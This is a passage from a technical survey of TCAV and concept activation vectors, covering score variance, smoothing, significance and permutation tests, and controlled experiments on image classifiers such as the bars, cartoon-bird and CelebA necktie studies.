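In the neutral column, an ordinary count behaves like a fair coin flip, with a variance of 1/4. Multi-run TCAV averages five independent counts, so its variance is 1/20. At α†, √N S/σ is a standard normal variable, so applying Φ to it gives a variable uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. At α*, the variance is arcsin(1/s)/(2π), which is 0.032 for s = 5, about a third less than for multi-run TCAV.

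For the clear input, splitting the data gives multi-run TCAV twelve times the variance of the ordinary count, because each of the five CAVs is noisier and sometimes gives the wrong sign. Whether splitting helps a whole class therefore depends on how many of its inputs are close to neutral.

None of the variances for the neutral input depends on N. Schnoor and colleagues criticize the ordinary count because more data does not make it more stable at zero, but the same is true of both settings they recommend. As N grows, the recommended curve becomes steeper at the same rate as the noise in S shrinks. With α†, a neutral concept still scores above 0.95 for an input in 5% of samples, however large the samples are. Here the calibrated score behaves like one minus a one-sided p-value. The result would move towards 0.5 only if the steepness stayed fixed as N grew, but the analyst would then need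 to choose a unit for S.

### From one input to a class

The noise level σ differs between inputs because their gradients differ. Schnoor and colleagues therefore standardize each input separately. For input i with gradient zᵢ, they compute

τᵢ² = zᵢ·(Σzᵢ) and tᵢ = S(xᵢ)/τᵢ

where Σ now stands for the covariance of the CAV itself, with the division by sample size already included. The class score is the average of Φ(κtᵢ). Setting κ = 1 gives the calibrated probability for each input, and κ = 1/√(s − 1) matches multi-run TCAV. Doubling the length of the CAV doubles both S and τ, so the score stays the same.

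For a difference of means, the analyst can compute τᵢ² without the full covariance matrix, which would be enormous for a large layer. The analyst takes the dot product of zᵢ with every random and every concept activation. Then τᵢ² is the variance of these products among the random examples divided by n₁, plus their variance among the concept examples divided by n₂.

In the toy network with 50 random examples, the input at a₂ = 1 has S = 0.2 and τ = 0.51 if we treat the concept average as fixed. So t = 0.39, and the input contributes 0.65 instead of 1. The input at a₂ = 1.25 contributes 0.36 instead of 0. These changes nearly cancel, so the class score over the five original inputs stays at 0.60.

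A class score with κ = 1 can be 0.7 because 70% of the inputs clearly have a positive sensitivity and the rest clearly do not, or because every input has a 70% probability of a positive sensitivity. With an affine head, all the values of t are equal, so 0.7 can only mean that the concept probably raises the logit for the whole class.

Schnoor and colleagues also prove that the smoothed score keeps its advantage over multi-run TCAV when the scores are computed for a whole class. This does not follow from the result for single inputs, because all the inputs share one CAV and their errors are therefore correlated. The proof starts from the CAV for the pooled data, which is the average of the subset CAVs. Given that average, the subset CAVs' deviations from it are pure noise, and the smoothed score is the expected multi-run score over that noise. The smoothed score therefore has the same mean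 as the multi-run score, and its variance and mean squared error are no larger. The theorem assumes normally distributed CAVs with a known covariance, and using an estimated covariance may weaken the guarantee.

### The experiment with bird attributes

Schnoor and colleagues tested the theory on CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs with labelled attributes. They kept the features of a ResNet-18 network fixed and trained a nonlinear head on top. They examined ten attributes and ten species with three versions of the network, using 40, 160 or 400 examples to compute the CAVs. For each setting they drew 250 samples and applied every method to them, with five subsets for multi-run TCAV.

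The ordinary count varied most between samples, and the score smoothed with α* varied least. The α* score's error for whole classes also stayed close to that of multi-run TCAV, as the theory predicts. The variance of the class score fell with more examples for every method, including the ordinary count, though generally more slowly than 1/N. Wenkmann and Garreau often saw this variance level off completely, but it did not here, perhaps because Schnoor and colleagues used the difference of means throughout.

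Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the concepts. The rank correlations between α* and multi-run TCAV, and between α† and the ordinary count, were both close to 1. Smoothing mainly gives a steadier score for each concept, so it adds little for an analyst who only wants to know which concepts score highest.

To judge the calibration, they needed a reference for the correct sign at each input, so they computed two reference CAVs. For the pooled reference, they subtracted the average for all birds without an attribute from the average for all birds with it. For the species-balanced reference, they took this difference within each species and then averaged over species, so that an attribute's CAV would not partly point towards the species in which it is common. The α† score gave the most accurate probabilities against the pooled reference, but the more cautious α* score was generally better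 against the species-balanced one.

### How to spend a sampling budget

The two groups give advice that seems to conflict. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend many runs of modest size for a stable score, while Schnoor and colleagues recommend a single CAV from all the data. The recommendations serve different quantities:

| Procedure | Recommended by | What it stabilizes |
|---|---|---|
| One CAV from all the data, as a difference of means | Wenkmann and Garreau | The direction and the sensitivities S(x) |
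| Many modest runs, with the scores averaged | Wenkmann and Garreau | The average count for CAVs of that sample size |
| One CAV from all the data, smoothed to match multi-run TCAV | Schnoor and colleagues | The same average, with no more variance under their model |
| One CAV from all the data, smoothed for calibration | Schnoor and colleagues | The probability of a positive sensitivity, except near neutrality |

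Both groups would pool the data for an analyst who needs the direction itself, for instance to steer a network. They disagree only about the score. For the score, the case for the newer proposal is stronger if the analyst uses the difference of means, because the proposal then estimates the same average as multi-run TCAV with less noise and needs only one CAV.

Repeated runs still have practical advantages. They work with any classifier, including a support vector machine for which the analyst has no simple covariance formula, and they let the analyst see the spread of the scores without assuming a normal distribution. They also take less computing time than it may seem, because the gradients do not depend on the CAV and the analyst can compute them once and reuse them in every run. Wenkmann and Garreau found that doubling the number of runs on a fixed budget increased the computing time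 by a factor of about 1.5. To cover the uncertainty from the concept examples as well, the analyst would need to resample those in each run.

### A precise estimate of the wrong direction

A calibrated probability accounts for sampling noise in the CAV, but not for the possibility that the CAV represents something other than the concept. In the earlier example of a network that detects vertical bars and ignores colour, suppose the red examples come from a source in which 55% have vertical bars, and the green examples from one in which 45% do. The difference of means then has an average component of 0.1 towards "vertical". With 50 pictures of each colour, the standard deviation of this component is about 0.1, so a typical sample has t = 1 and a calibrated score of 0.84. With 5,000 of each, t is about 10 and the score is practically 1. The larger sample would make an analyst almost certain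 that red raises the logit, even though the network ignores colour.

The probability is correct for the direction that the examples define, but calling that direction "red" is a mistake. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call this problem entanglement, where a CAV labelled "striped" may also encode "red". In their tests on a skin cancer classifier, choosing different examples without the concept substantially changed what a CAV meant. Redrawing examples from the same pool does not expose this problem, because every draw has the same tendency.

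The bird experiment shows a mild case of this. As the number of examples grew, the class-level error against the species-balanced reference rose slightly for some of the smoothed scores. Schnoor and colleagues attribute the rise to the gap between the pooled direction and the species-balanced one, which became easier to see as sampling noise shrank.

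## Significance tests and concepts that should not matter

Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, and therefore a score, even if the "concept" pictures have nothing in common. In 2018, Kim and colleagues proposed a significance test to screen out meaningless results, and they published only the scores that passed it. Researchers still use versions of this test, so readers often see only the scores that pass.

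### The test in the paper and the test in the code

In the 2018 paper, the analyst trains many CAVs for one concept, typically 500, each with a different set of random pictures. A two-sided t-test then compares the average score with 0.5:

t = (average score − 0.5) / (d/√s)

Here s is the number of runs and d is the standard deviation of their scores. A large positive or negative t gives a small p-value, which is the probability of a t at least that extreme if the true average score were 0.5. If the p-value is below a threshold such as 0.05, the concept counts as related to the class.

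Analysts who run many tests will get some small p-values by chance. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. Kim and colleagues divided by 2, although they tested several concepts per class and, in the image classifier GoogLeNet, every layer. They report that the test worked as intended at least once, when "dotted" had a high score for zebra at one layer but failed the test.

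The released code uses a different test. Schrouff and colleagues noted in 2021, after consulting TCAV's developers, that it compares the concept's scores with scores from random CAVs instead of with the fixed value 0.5. Captum's *TCAV NLP*, a tutorial on applying the method to text, also imports a two-sample t-test. If the analyst draws both sets of pictures afresh for every random CAV, the random scores average 0.5 by symmetry, so the two tests usually agree. The code's test is somewhat stricter because the random scores also vary. With equal spreads and equal numbers of runs, its t statistic is smaller by a factor of about 1.4.

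### More runs, smaller p-values

Suppose that a concept's scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Whether the concept passes the test against 0.5 depends on how many CAVs the analyst trains:

| Runs | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.048 |
| 500 | 4.47 | 0.00001 |

The score is equally close to neutral in every row. With 500 runs, even an average of 0.509 would be significant at the 0.05 level. Averages in a trained network are rarely exactly 0.5, so with enough runs almost any concept becomes significant. The example on Kim and colleagues' code page uses 2 random experiments, so an analyst who follows it could easily disagree with one who follows the paper about which concepts matter.

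Wenkmann and Garreau recommend many runs of modest size to get a stable score. But t grows as √s, where s is the number of runs, so a small p-value may mean only that the analyst measured a negligible difference very precisely.

Aslam and colleagues count lower p-values as an advantage of the difference of means over support vector machines. For Inception-v3 on skin images, for example, the average p-value was 0.025 with the difference of means and 0.115 with support vector machines. Steadier scores give lower p-values, but a CAV that leans towards the same wrong feature in every run can give very steady scores too.

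### Runs that share their concept pictures

The t-test treats the runs as independent evidence about the concept, but any peculiarity of the concept pictures that they share affects every run.

The problem is easiest to see at a layer with an affine head, where each run scores exactly 0 or 1. If the CAV is a difference of means, a run scores 1 when the concept pictures have a higher average logit than that run's random pictures. If the "concept" set is another random set of the same size, its average logit is equally likely to take any rank among the s + 1 sets, so the number of runs that score 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to s.

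With 20 runs, the t-test against 0.5 gives a significant result if at most 5 runs or at least 15 runs score 1. That covers 12 of the 21 possible counts, so a meaningless concept passes 57% of the time instead of 5%. With 500 runs, it passes 91% of the time. (These figures count unanimous runs as significant, although their standard deviation is zero and t is undefined.)

Unanimous runs can be weaker evidence than they look. Aslam and colleagues list many scores of 1.000 with a standard deviation of 0.000, some of them at layers with affine heads. If 30 runs at such a layer share their concept pictures, they all agree when the concept set has the highest or lowest average logit of the 31 sets. A meaningless set would meet that condition with probability 2/31, or about 6%, so unanimity alone would just miss the 0.05 level.

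Rahman and colleagues avoided part of this problem by drawing new concept pictures for each of their 20 runs. However, their comparison scores came from pairing one fixed random set with other random sets. By the same reasoning, the average of those scores at the last layer could be far from 0.5 by chance.

### Permutation tests

Pfau and colleagues proposed replacing the t-test with a permutation test, which compares the real CAV with CAVs trained on shuffled labels. With 50 striped pictures and 50 others, it works as follows:

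1. Train a CAV with the true labels and find how far its score is from 0.5. A score of 0.9 has a distance of 0.4.
2. Shuffle the labels, so that "striped" falls on an arbitrary 50 of the 100 pictures.
3. Train a CAV with the shuffled labels and find the distance of its score from 0.5.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Pfau and colleagues used 500 shuffles.
5. The p-value is the share of shuffled CAVs whose distance is at least as large as the real one. If 60 of 500 have a distance of 0.4 or more, it is 0.12.

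Extra shuffles make this share more precise but do not push it towards zero. A score of 0.52 fails the permutation test if most shuffled CAVs have scores further from 0.5, whether the analyst uses 500 shuffles or 50,000. This test compares one CAV with the full spread of shuffled CAVs, whereas the t-test against random CAVs compares averages, whose uncertainty shrinks with more runs. Pfau and colleagues also found that the shuffled CAVs did not follow a normal distribution and that the t-test underestimated their variance.

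This version of the test fails at a layer with an affine head. Every CAV there scores 0 or 1, so every shuffled CAV is as far from 0.5 as the real one, and the p-value is always 1. The analyst can fix this by comparing the sensitivities themselves instead of counting how many are positive. If the CAV is an unscaled difference of means, the sensitivity at such a layer is the difference between the two sets' average logits, so the procedure becomes the standard permutation test for a difference between two averages.

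### Colour for aprons and texture for sharks

To measure how often each test gives false positives, Pfau and colleagues tested concepts that should not matter. For each kind of concept, they chose the first ImageNet class in label order that seemed unrelated to it: apron for colour and great white shark for texture. They tested five evenly spaced layers of GoogLeNet and counted every significant result as a false positive.

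| | Colour for apron: before correction | After | Texture for shark: before correction | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV with a t-test | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Finite step with a permutation test | 5% | 0% | 13% | 0% |

TCAV gave a significant result for every concept at every layer. The Bonferroni correction didn't change this, presumably because the p-values were far below even the corrected threshold.

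The other percentages rest on few tests. They fit 1 significant result in 20 tests and 2 in 15, the totals that four colours and three textures at five layers would give. The corrected test is also very strict. With 20 tests the threshold is 0.0025, so at most one of the 500 shuffled CAVs may match the real one. A test this strict could miss real effects, so Pfau and colleagues also reran two of the experiments from 2018. Their method still found significant results at some layers but not others, whereas the t-test again found every result significant.

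Their method differs from TCAV in two ways, since it also replaces the derivative with a finite step. To separate the two changes, they combined each scoring method with each test, again using texture and the shark class, without correction:

| Test | TCAV's derivative | Finite step |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 100% | 93% |
| Comparison with random directions | 80% | 40% |
| Permutation test | 60% | 13% |

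Changing only the score lowers the rate from 100% to 93%, changing only the test lowers it to 60%, and changing both lowers it to 13%. Changing the test therefore has a larger effect than changing the score, but a permutation test alone does not solve TCAV's problem. Random directions are an easier comparison than shuffled labels, probably because activations vary much more in some directions than in others and CAVs from shuffled labels reflect this.

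### Were the concepts really irrelevant?

Pfau and colleagues chose the controls by intuition, and they acknowledge that nobody knows whether GoogLeNet responds to colour in aprons or texture in sharks. It may well do so, since stripes are evidence for other animals, so a step towards stripes could lower the shark logit, and aprons may be more often white than green. The 60% figure somewhat supports this objection. If the labels made no difference to the score, a permutation test would be significant only about 5% of the time, so some of the texture directions probably did affect the shark logit more consistently than directions from shuffled labels, either because the network responds to texture or because the CAVs also picked up something else.

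The objection casts doubt on the term "false positive", but a t-test that every concept passes at every layer cannot help an analyst choose which concepts to report, even if all the effects are real.

Pfau and colleagues mention an untrained network as an alternative control, since it cannot have learned to use any concept. They note that CAVs are often less accurate in such a network, so a low false-positive rate there may not hold for trained networks. Another problem is that a head with random weights still has a nonzero slope along almost any direction.

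Rahman and colleagues used a control that falls between these two. They trained a classifier on skin images with shuffled melanoma labels, so it had useful image features but had learned nothing real about melanoma. They measured each concept's effect as its average TCAV score minus the average score from random CAVs. The largest effect in this control was 0.83 times the typical largest effect in the real melanoma classifiers, far above the limit of 0.25 they had set in advance.

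This is a ratio of effect sizes, not a false-positive rate, and it comes from a single control. It is also partly a result of how TCAV counts signs, since a tiny slope counts as much as a steep one. The control's logits barely varied between images, with a standard deviation of 0.12 against 2.1 to 3.4 for most of the melanoma classifiers. The researchers also tried two other methods, whose ratios were about 0.02 but rose to nearly 0.5 after adjustment for the spread of the logits. They concluded that one such control could not rank the methods. They later trained 17 more controls but did not run TCAV on them.

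### Encoding and response need separate tests

Analysts can also use shuffled labels to test whether the network encodes the concept. Schrouff and colleagues resample the concept data 100 times. For each resample, they train one CAV with the true labels and ten with shuffled labels, then compare the classifiers' accuracy on held-out examples. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled-label classifiers are at least as accurate as the one trained with true labels, the concept passes the test.

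To test whether the logit responds to the concept, the analyst must compare the scores or sensitivities of the real CAVs with those of the shuffled CAVs. Schrouff and colleagues do this as a separate step. An analyst who calls a concept "significant" should therefore state which quantity they tested.

A CAV can pass both tests and still point partly towards another feature, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and every feature of the pictures, not only the concept. In the network that detects bar orientation, colour had significant scores at two of the three layers.

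### Current practice

The t-test remains common. Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs per concept and compare their scores with those of CAVs trained on pairs of random sets. They use Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, with a significance threshold of 0.01 to reduce false discoveries. They also interpret each concept's score relative to the average random score, which is often very close to 0.5, rather than to 0.5 itself.

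In 2026, Aslam and colleagues used 30 CAVs and a two-sided t-test at the 0.05 level. Rahman and colleagues used Welch's test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among significant results. Wenkmann and Garreau also describe a t-test as the last step of the method. Schnoor and colleagues recommend using a single CAV, which leaves no set of repeated scores to test.

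An analyst who wants to keep repeated runs can avoid the problem of shared concept pictures by using decoys, which are sets of random pictures. The analyst draws 99 decoy sets of 50 pictures each, computes a multi-run score for each decoy set and for the set of 50 striped pictures in exactly the same way, and ranks the 100 scores. If the striped set has the highest or lowest score, with no ties, the two-sided p-value is 0.02. More runs per set make each score steadier, but a p-value below 0.02 requires more decoy sets.

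If the striped pictures are all close-ups of fabric and the random ones are ordinary photographs, comparing their scores is still too weak a test. The analyst also needs close-ups of other textures, such as dots or checks, to see whether they score just as high.

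## Experiments with models trained so that the relevant concept is known

When TCAV gives a significant score to a concept that seems irrelevant, the score may be misleading, or the network may respond to the concept after all. Researchers can settle such questions by building training data so that a network must use one concept or has no reason to use another, then comparing the TCAV score with what they know about the network.

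### Captions on photographs

In their 2018 paper, Kim and colleagues wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. The noise level was the chance that a photograph carried a random word, such as "rabbit", instead of the name of its class. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level between 0 and 1. Each network could learn to classify from the photograph, the caption or both.

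To find out whether the network had learned to use the picture or the caption, they measured its accuracy on pictures without captions. If the accuracy stayed high, they concluded that the network had used the picture. They then trained an "image" CAV on each class's pictures and a "caption" CAV on captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels.

For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the image concept scored high in all four. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, and so did the score for the image concept. The researchers also showed 50 people saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the output. They identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

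This result is encouraging but imprecise. Kim and colleagues judged the agreement from plots for cabs and cucumbers, without measuring it numerically. Accuracy without captions also shows only that the network can classify from the picture alone. It doesn't distinguish a network that ignores captions from one that can recognize a cab equally well from the picture or the caption. Putting the caption "cucumber" on pictures of cabs would distinguish them.

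The image concept was also an easy test. A CAV trained on pictures of cabs points towards cabs, so moving activations along it should raise the "cab" logit in any network that recognizes cabs by sight. A concept that the network encodes but does not use in its predictions would be a harder test.

### Coloured bars

Schrouff and colleagues ran this harder test in 2021. They trained a small three-layer network to classify whether a bar was horizontal or vertical. Each image was 100 by 100 pixels and showed a red or green bar on a noisy black background, with colour independent of orientation. The network classified every test image correctly.

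Changing the colour of each bar and leaving the rest of the image alone moved the predicted probability by only 0.0011 on average, which confirmed that the network ignored colour. Yet linear classifiers could classify the colour perfectly from all three layers, so the network still encoded it.

TCAV nevertheless gave colour a significant score in two of the three layers. The sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation, but the score counts only how many are positive, not how large they are. The colour sensitivities were positive in the first two layers and negative in the third, so an analyst who trusted them would have concluded that the effect of colour reverses inside the network. When the researchers resampled the images used to train the CAV, the score for an irrelevant concept typically jumped between 0 and 1 instead of staying near 0.5. A slight overlap between the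 colour CAV and the orientation direction is enough to cause this, as the earlier calculation with bars showed.

### Integrated conceptual sensitivity

Schrouff and colleagues' remedy, integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS), measures how much of the change in the output between a baseline and the input lies along the CAV. If the baseline has activations a′ and the CAV v has length 1, then

ICS(x) = v·(f(x) − a′) × m

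where m is the average slope of the output along v on the straight line from a′ to f(x). The output here is the class's probability, not its logit. To summarize a class, the researchers average ICS over its inputs instead of counting signs.

For a network with two classes, ICS has a simple form at the last layer. Let z = w·a + b be the logit and p the probability, and take as baseline the nearest activations at which the network is undecided, with p = 0.5. These lie at a distance z/|w| from the input, in the direction of w. If c is the cosine of the angle between v and w, the distance along v is cz/|w|. The average slope along v is c|w|(p − 0.5)/z, because the probability changes by p − 0.5 while the logit changes by z. Multiplying the two gives

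ICS(x) = c²(p − 0.5)

The squared cosine explains why ICS handles the bars so much better than the count. For an input with p close to 1:

| Cosine between CAV and w | TCAV score | ICS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.005 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.005 |

If a colour CAV points slightly towards "vertical" in one run and slightly away from it in the next, its TCAV score changes from 1 to 0, while its ICS stays at 0.005. In the bars network, ICS was close to 0 for colour. For orientation, it was about 0.5 for vertical bars and −0.5 for horizontal bars.

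Squaring also makes ICS sensitive to a poorly estimated CAV. If a concept matters but its CAV is poorly estimated and has a cosine of only 0.3, ICS loses 91% of its value, while the count still has the right sign. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Reversing the CAV also leaves ICS unchanged if the baseline stays fixed, because both factors change sign. ICS then measures how much the network relies on the axis from red to green, but not which end favours the class.

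### Choosing a baseline

A network may not treat a baseline as the absence of information, though that is what a baseline is meant to represent. The bars network gave a black image a 62% probability of being vertical and a white image 100%. At the last layer of such a network, ICS is proportional to the difference between the input's probability and the baseline's. With a white baseline, a vertical bar should therefore score close to 0 for orientation, even though orientation is the only thing the network uses.

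Another baseline subtracts λv from the input's own activations, where the analyst chooses λ. The size of ICS then depends heavily on λ, because a very small λ makes every concept seem unimportant and a very large one lets almost any direction change the prediction. The researchers left the choice of λ to future work.

### Two networks, one concept

To compare ICS with the count, Schrouff and colleagues used a contrast score that Mengjiao Yang and Been Kim had proposed. It needs one network trained to predict the concept and another that has no use for it:

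contrast = score in the first network − highest score for any class in the second

For colour, the first network predicts colour and the second predicts orientation. The ideal contrast is supposed to be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 with the ordinary count, and positive and as large as possible with ICS.

On the bars, the count's median contrasts at the three layers were 0.93, 0.00 and 1.00 for colour, and 0.00, 0.00 and 1.00 for orientation. With ICS and the undecided baseline, all six medians were between 0.34 and 0.47.

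An analyst could have avoided some of the count's failures on orientation by first checking whether the network encodes the concept. In the network that predicts colour, classifiers could barely detect orientation, with an AUC between 51% and 59%. AUC is the chance of ranking a random concept example above a random other example. The same check would not have helped with colour, because the network that predicts orientation encodes colour perfectly.

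The researchers repeated the comparison on more realistic images, which Yang and Kim had made by pasting objects such as dogs and backpacks into scenes such as bedrooms. The images combined ten kinds of object with ten kinds of scene, balanced so that neither predicted the other. One network was trained to name the object and reached a test accuracy of about 80%, and another was trained to name the scene and reached about 91%. Yang and Kim had already found that the accuracy of such networks falls to chance when the part they were trained to name is missing.

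These are the median contrasts at the last layer of ResNet-50:

| Concept | Ordinary count | ICS, λ = 100 | ICS, black image | ICS, undecided baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Bird | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Bamboo forest | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Bedroom | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Bowling alley | 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

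ICS is positive in every case, but its value varies with the baseline. For each concept, the largest value is at least 12 times the smallest. A reader who saw only the value of 0.05 for "backpack" might conclude that the object network hardly uses backpacks.

The contrast score also puts the count at a disadvantage because it uses the highest score over the second network's classes. Suppose an irrelevant concept scores 0 or 1 with equal probability for each of ten classes, independently. The highest score is then 1 in 1,023 of 1,024 cases, so the contrast is almost always 0, although the average score is 0.5. Four of the six medians for the count are 0 or close to it. The medians of 1.00 are harder to explain, since they require a score of 0 for every class in the second network. A possible cause is the penalty used to fit the CAVs, which can set weights to exactly zero.

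Schrouff and colleagues conclude that ICS is the more faithful measure. Their results support this for the deepest layers but not for every layer. Two stages before the last layer of ResNet-50, the count's median contrasts were between 0.37 and 0.70, fairly close to the supposed ideal. ICS with λ = 100 gave only 0.06 to 0.09 for the three objects. Both measures' confidence intervals for these objects included zero, though the count's were much wider. With a black image as the baseline, ICS was at most 0.02 for any of the six concepts.

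The squared cosine probably also explains this. Earlier layers have far more activations, so a CAV fitted to the same number of pictures tends to lie further from the true direction. On the bars, the contrast for ICS fell from 45% to 15% when the researchers reduced the number of training examples per activation from 30 to 0.1. Adding flipped and recoloured copies of the training pictures recovered some of the loss in most layers of the networks for objects and scenes.

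### Why a classifier's weights are not the concept's direction

ICS makes small errors in the CAV less harmful but does not correct them. *Navigating Neural Space* attributes many of these errors to using a classifier's weights as the CAV. As an earlier example showed, some of these weights may only cancel noise.

The paper proves this for a case with two activations. The concept adds 1 to the first activation and nothing to the second, so its true direction is (1, 0). Both activations carry independent noise with variance s², plus a shared noise term along the direction (sin τ, cos τ). Among weights of the form (1, w₂), all of which keep the same gap between the two groups' averages, the one with the least noise has

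w₂ = −sin τ cos τ / (s² + cos² τ)

With τ = 45° and s² = 0.1, w₂ is −0.83. Using the weights (1, −0.83) instead of (1, 0) reduces the variance of the weighted sum from 0.60 to 0.18, so the classifier separates the groups much better, but its direction is now 40° away from the concept's.

The scale of the activations causes a similar problem. Multiplying the concept's activation by 1,000 makes the effect of adding the concept 1,000 times as large, but an unpenalized logistic regression can then make the same predictions with a thousandth of the old weight on that activation. Its CAV therefore points less in the concept's direction.

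The proposed alternative, a pattern-based CAV, comes from a regression that predicts each activation from the concept label, rather than the label from the activations. Noise unrelated to the label averages out, and rescaling an activation rescales its entry in the CAV by the same factor. When the label is either "present" or "absent", the CAV is the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept.

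The researchers checked the directions in trained networks using pairs of images that differed only in the concept, such as a skin image with and without a timestamp. The difference between the pair's activations gives the true direction for that image. In VGG-16, pattern-based CAVs were closer to this direction than CAVs from support vector machines at all 13 convolutional layers, on three datasets. The support vector machines were more accurate at detecting whether an image contained the concept, so choosing a CAV by accuracy alone would have given the worse direction.

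### A concept that the network ignores, and one that it must use

*Navigating Neural Space* also tests how these directions affect TCAV. The first test is the two-dimensional one described earlier. The linear model ignores the concept because its weights, (1, −1), have a dot product of zero with the concept's direction, (1, 1). Only the classifier's CAV gives a nonzero sensitivity.

The paper gives the expected TCAV score as 0.5, but its plot shows the sensitivity. A single CAV cannot score 0.5 here because the model is affine. Only an average over many slightly different CAVs would be close to 0.5. A better direction therefore corrects the sensitivity in this test but does not make a single TCAV score interpretable.

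The second test uses a concept that the network cannot do without. The researchers generated pictures of cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by one part, such as a red wing of a certain shape. All other parts were random. They trained three networks and measured how far the TCAV score for the defining part was from 0.5, using the last convolutional layer. The largest possible distance is 0.5:

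| Network | Pattern-based CAV | CAVs from classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.5 | below 0.5 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.5 | below 0.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The classifiers were lasso, logistic regression, ridge regression and a support vector machine. In VGG-16, noise in the classifier's CAV was sometimes larger than the real effect, so the sensitivity to a defining wing was negative.

The paper suggests that ResNet-18 was less vulnerable because its sensitivity was spread over the whole image. A simpler explanation may be that the researchers took the activations after ResNet-18's last block, which would make the head affine and let even a random CAV reach the full distance of 0.5.

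The distance from 0.5 also doesn't show whether the score is above or below 0.5. A defining part should have a score of 1, but a CAV that gave it a score of 0 would look equally good.

Retraining gives more direct evidence about the directions. The researchers added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma images in a skin dataset so that networks would learn the timestamp as a shortcut. They then retrained each network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the timestamp CAV. When every test image had a timestamp, VGG-16's accuracy was 28% before retraining, 36% after retraining with a support vector machine's CAV, and 69% after retraining with the pattern-based CAV. But in a ResNet-18 that had learned to use the brightness of hand X-rays, accuracy was higher with the CAV from logistic regression (74%) than with the pattern-based one (67%).

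### Neckties and blond hair

In 2026, Aslam and colleagues trained networks on CelebA, a dataset of real photographs, to tell whether a person has blond hair. In this dataset, 99.35% of blond people wear no necktie, so the researchers expected the networks to learn to use a necktie as evidence against blond hair. The necktie concept should then have a high TCAV score for the class "not blond".

Aslam and colleagues trained 30 CAVs per layer to separate pictures with neckties from pictures without them, and tested five layers in each of three networks. With the difference of means, the TCAV score was 1.000 in all 15 layers, with no variation between runs. With support vector machines, it was above 0.87 in 12 layers, but in the other three it was between 0.45 and 0.53 and did not differ significantly from 0.5. They concluded that both methods had found the right direction, which is hard to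 reconcile with the support vector machine results in those three layers.

The expected answer is also less certain than in the experiments with bars and birds. The figure of 99.35% means little without the corresponding figure for people who are not blond. If 99.35% of them also wore no necktie, neckties would be uncorrelated with blond hair. Even a strong correlation shows only that a network could have learned the shortcut. The network could have relied on the hair alone, and Aslam and colleagues did not edit neckties in or out of the photographs to check. They also report no control concept that should have scored near 0.5.

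The most serious problem, noted earlier, is that neckties in CelebA appear mostly on men. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, studied networks trained on the same blond-hair task and found that even pattern-based CAVs of such correlated attributes overlap. When they used the necktie CAV to add a necktie to a generated face, it could also add a moustache. A network that ignored neckties but treated a masculine face as evidence against blond hair could therefore also give the necktie concept a score of 1.

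One proposed remedy is to train all the CAVs together, with a penalty on any pair that is not perpendicular. The resulting CAVs were almost perpendicular and separated the concepts nearly as well as before. But many sets of directions are perpendicular, and separating the concepts in the same photographs, where those concepts are correlated, doesn't show which set is right.

Aslam and colleagues note that the classifiers behind their scores were all more than 75% accurate, but this is weak evidence that the classifiers learned the intended concepts. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, show that a classifier can score well above chance without being trained on any examples of the concept. For each of 148 kinds of object, they trained an ordinary classifier on ResNet-50's activations and collected pictures that it wrongly labelled as containing the object. They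 then trained a second classifier to recognize these mistakes, so the training set for "horse" contained no horses. On new pictures with and without the object, the ordinary classifiers were 81% accurate on average and the second ones 74%, where chance is 50%.

The cosine similarity between the two CAVs averaged 0.62, compared with 0.44 for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary CAVs largely represent things that merely accompany the concept. But how the pictures were selected may explain part of the similarity. The mistakes are by definition pictures that lie far along the first CAV, so a classifier trained on them will tend to recover that direction even if the first CAV represents the concept perfectly.

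### Failures of the score and failures of the direction

An analyst can often find the source of a failure by changing one part of the method at a time. In the bars network, ICS gave colour a value near zero with the same kind of CAV that had produced significant TCAV scores. The CAV's direction was slightly off, but this produced a misleading result only because the TCAV score gives a tiny sensitivity the same weight as a large one. The score also causes the jumps between 0 and 1 for irrelevant concepts, because even with a more accurate CAV, each sensitivity still falls on one side of zero or the other.

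In the linear model that ignores the concept, the sensitivity itself was wrong because the classifier's CAV had the wrong direction. Replacing it with a pattern-based CAV corrected the sensitivity. The same replacement restored the full score for the birds' defining parts in VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0.

Neither change would be enough for the neckties. If the CAV partly represents "man", the difference of means gives a steadier estimate of that mixed direction, and ICS measures how much the network relies on it. The error is again in the direction, but it comes from the example pictures, so the analyst needs pictures of men without neckties and of women with them to correct it.

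## Experiments that change the input or the activations

An analyst who knows what a network could have learned from its training data still has to find out what it did learn. The most direct way is to change the concept in an input, run the network again and compare the outputs, as Schrouff and colleagues did when they recoloured their bars. Other researchers have made such comparisons across whole datasets to see how well TCAV predicts the differences. Their results depend partly on how they changed the concept, because each method rests on an assumption about what else stays the same.

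### A step of fixed length

Pfau and colleagues call their method Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV). It measures what happens to the class's probability after a step of fixed length along the CAV. If p(a) is the probability that the head computes from activations a, and the CAV v has length 1, the effect on input x is

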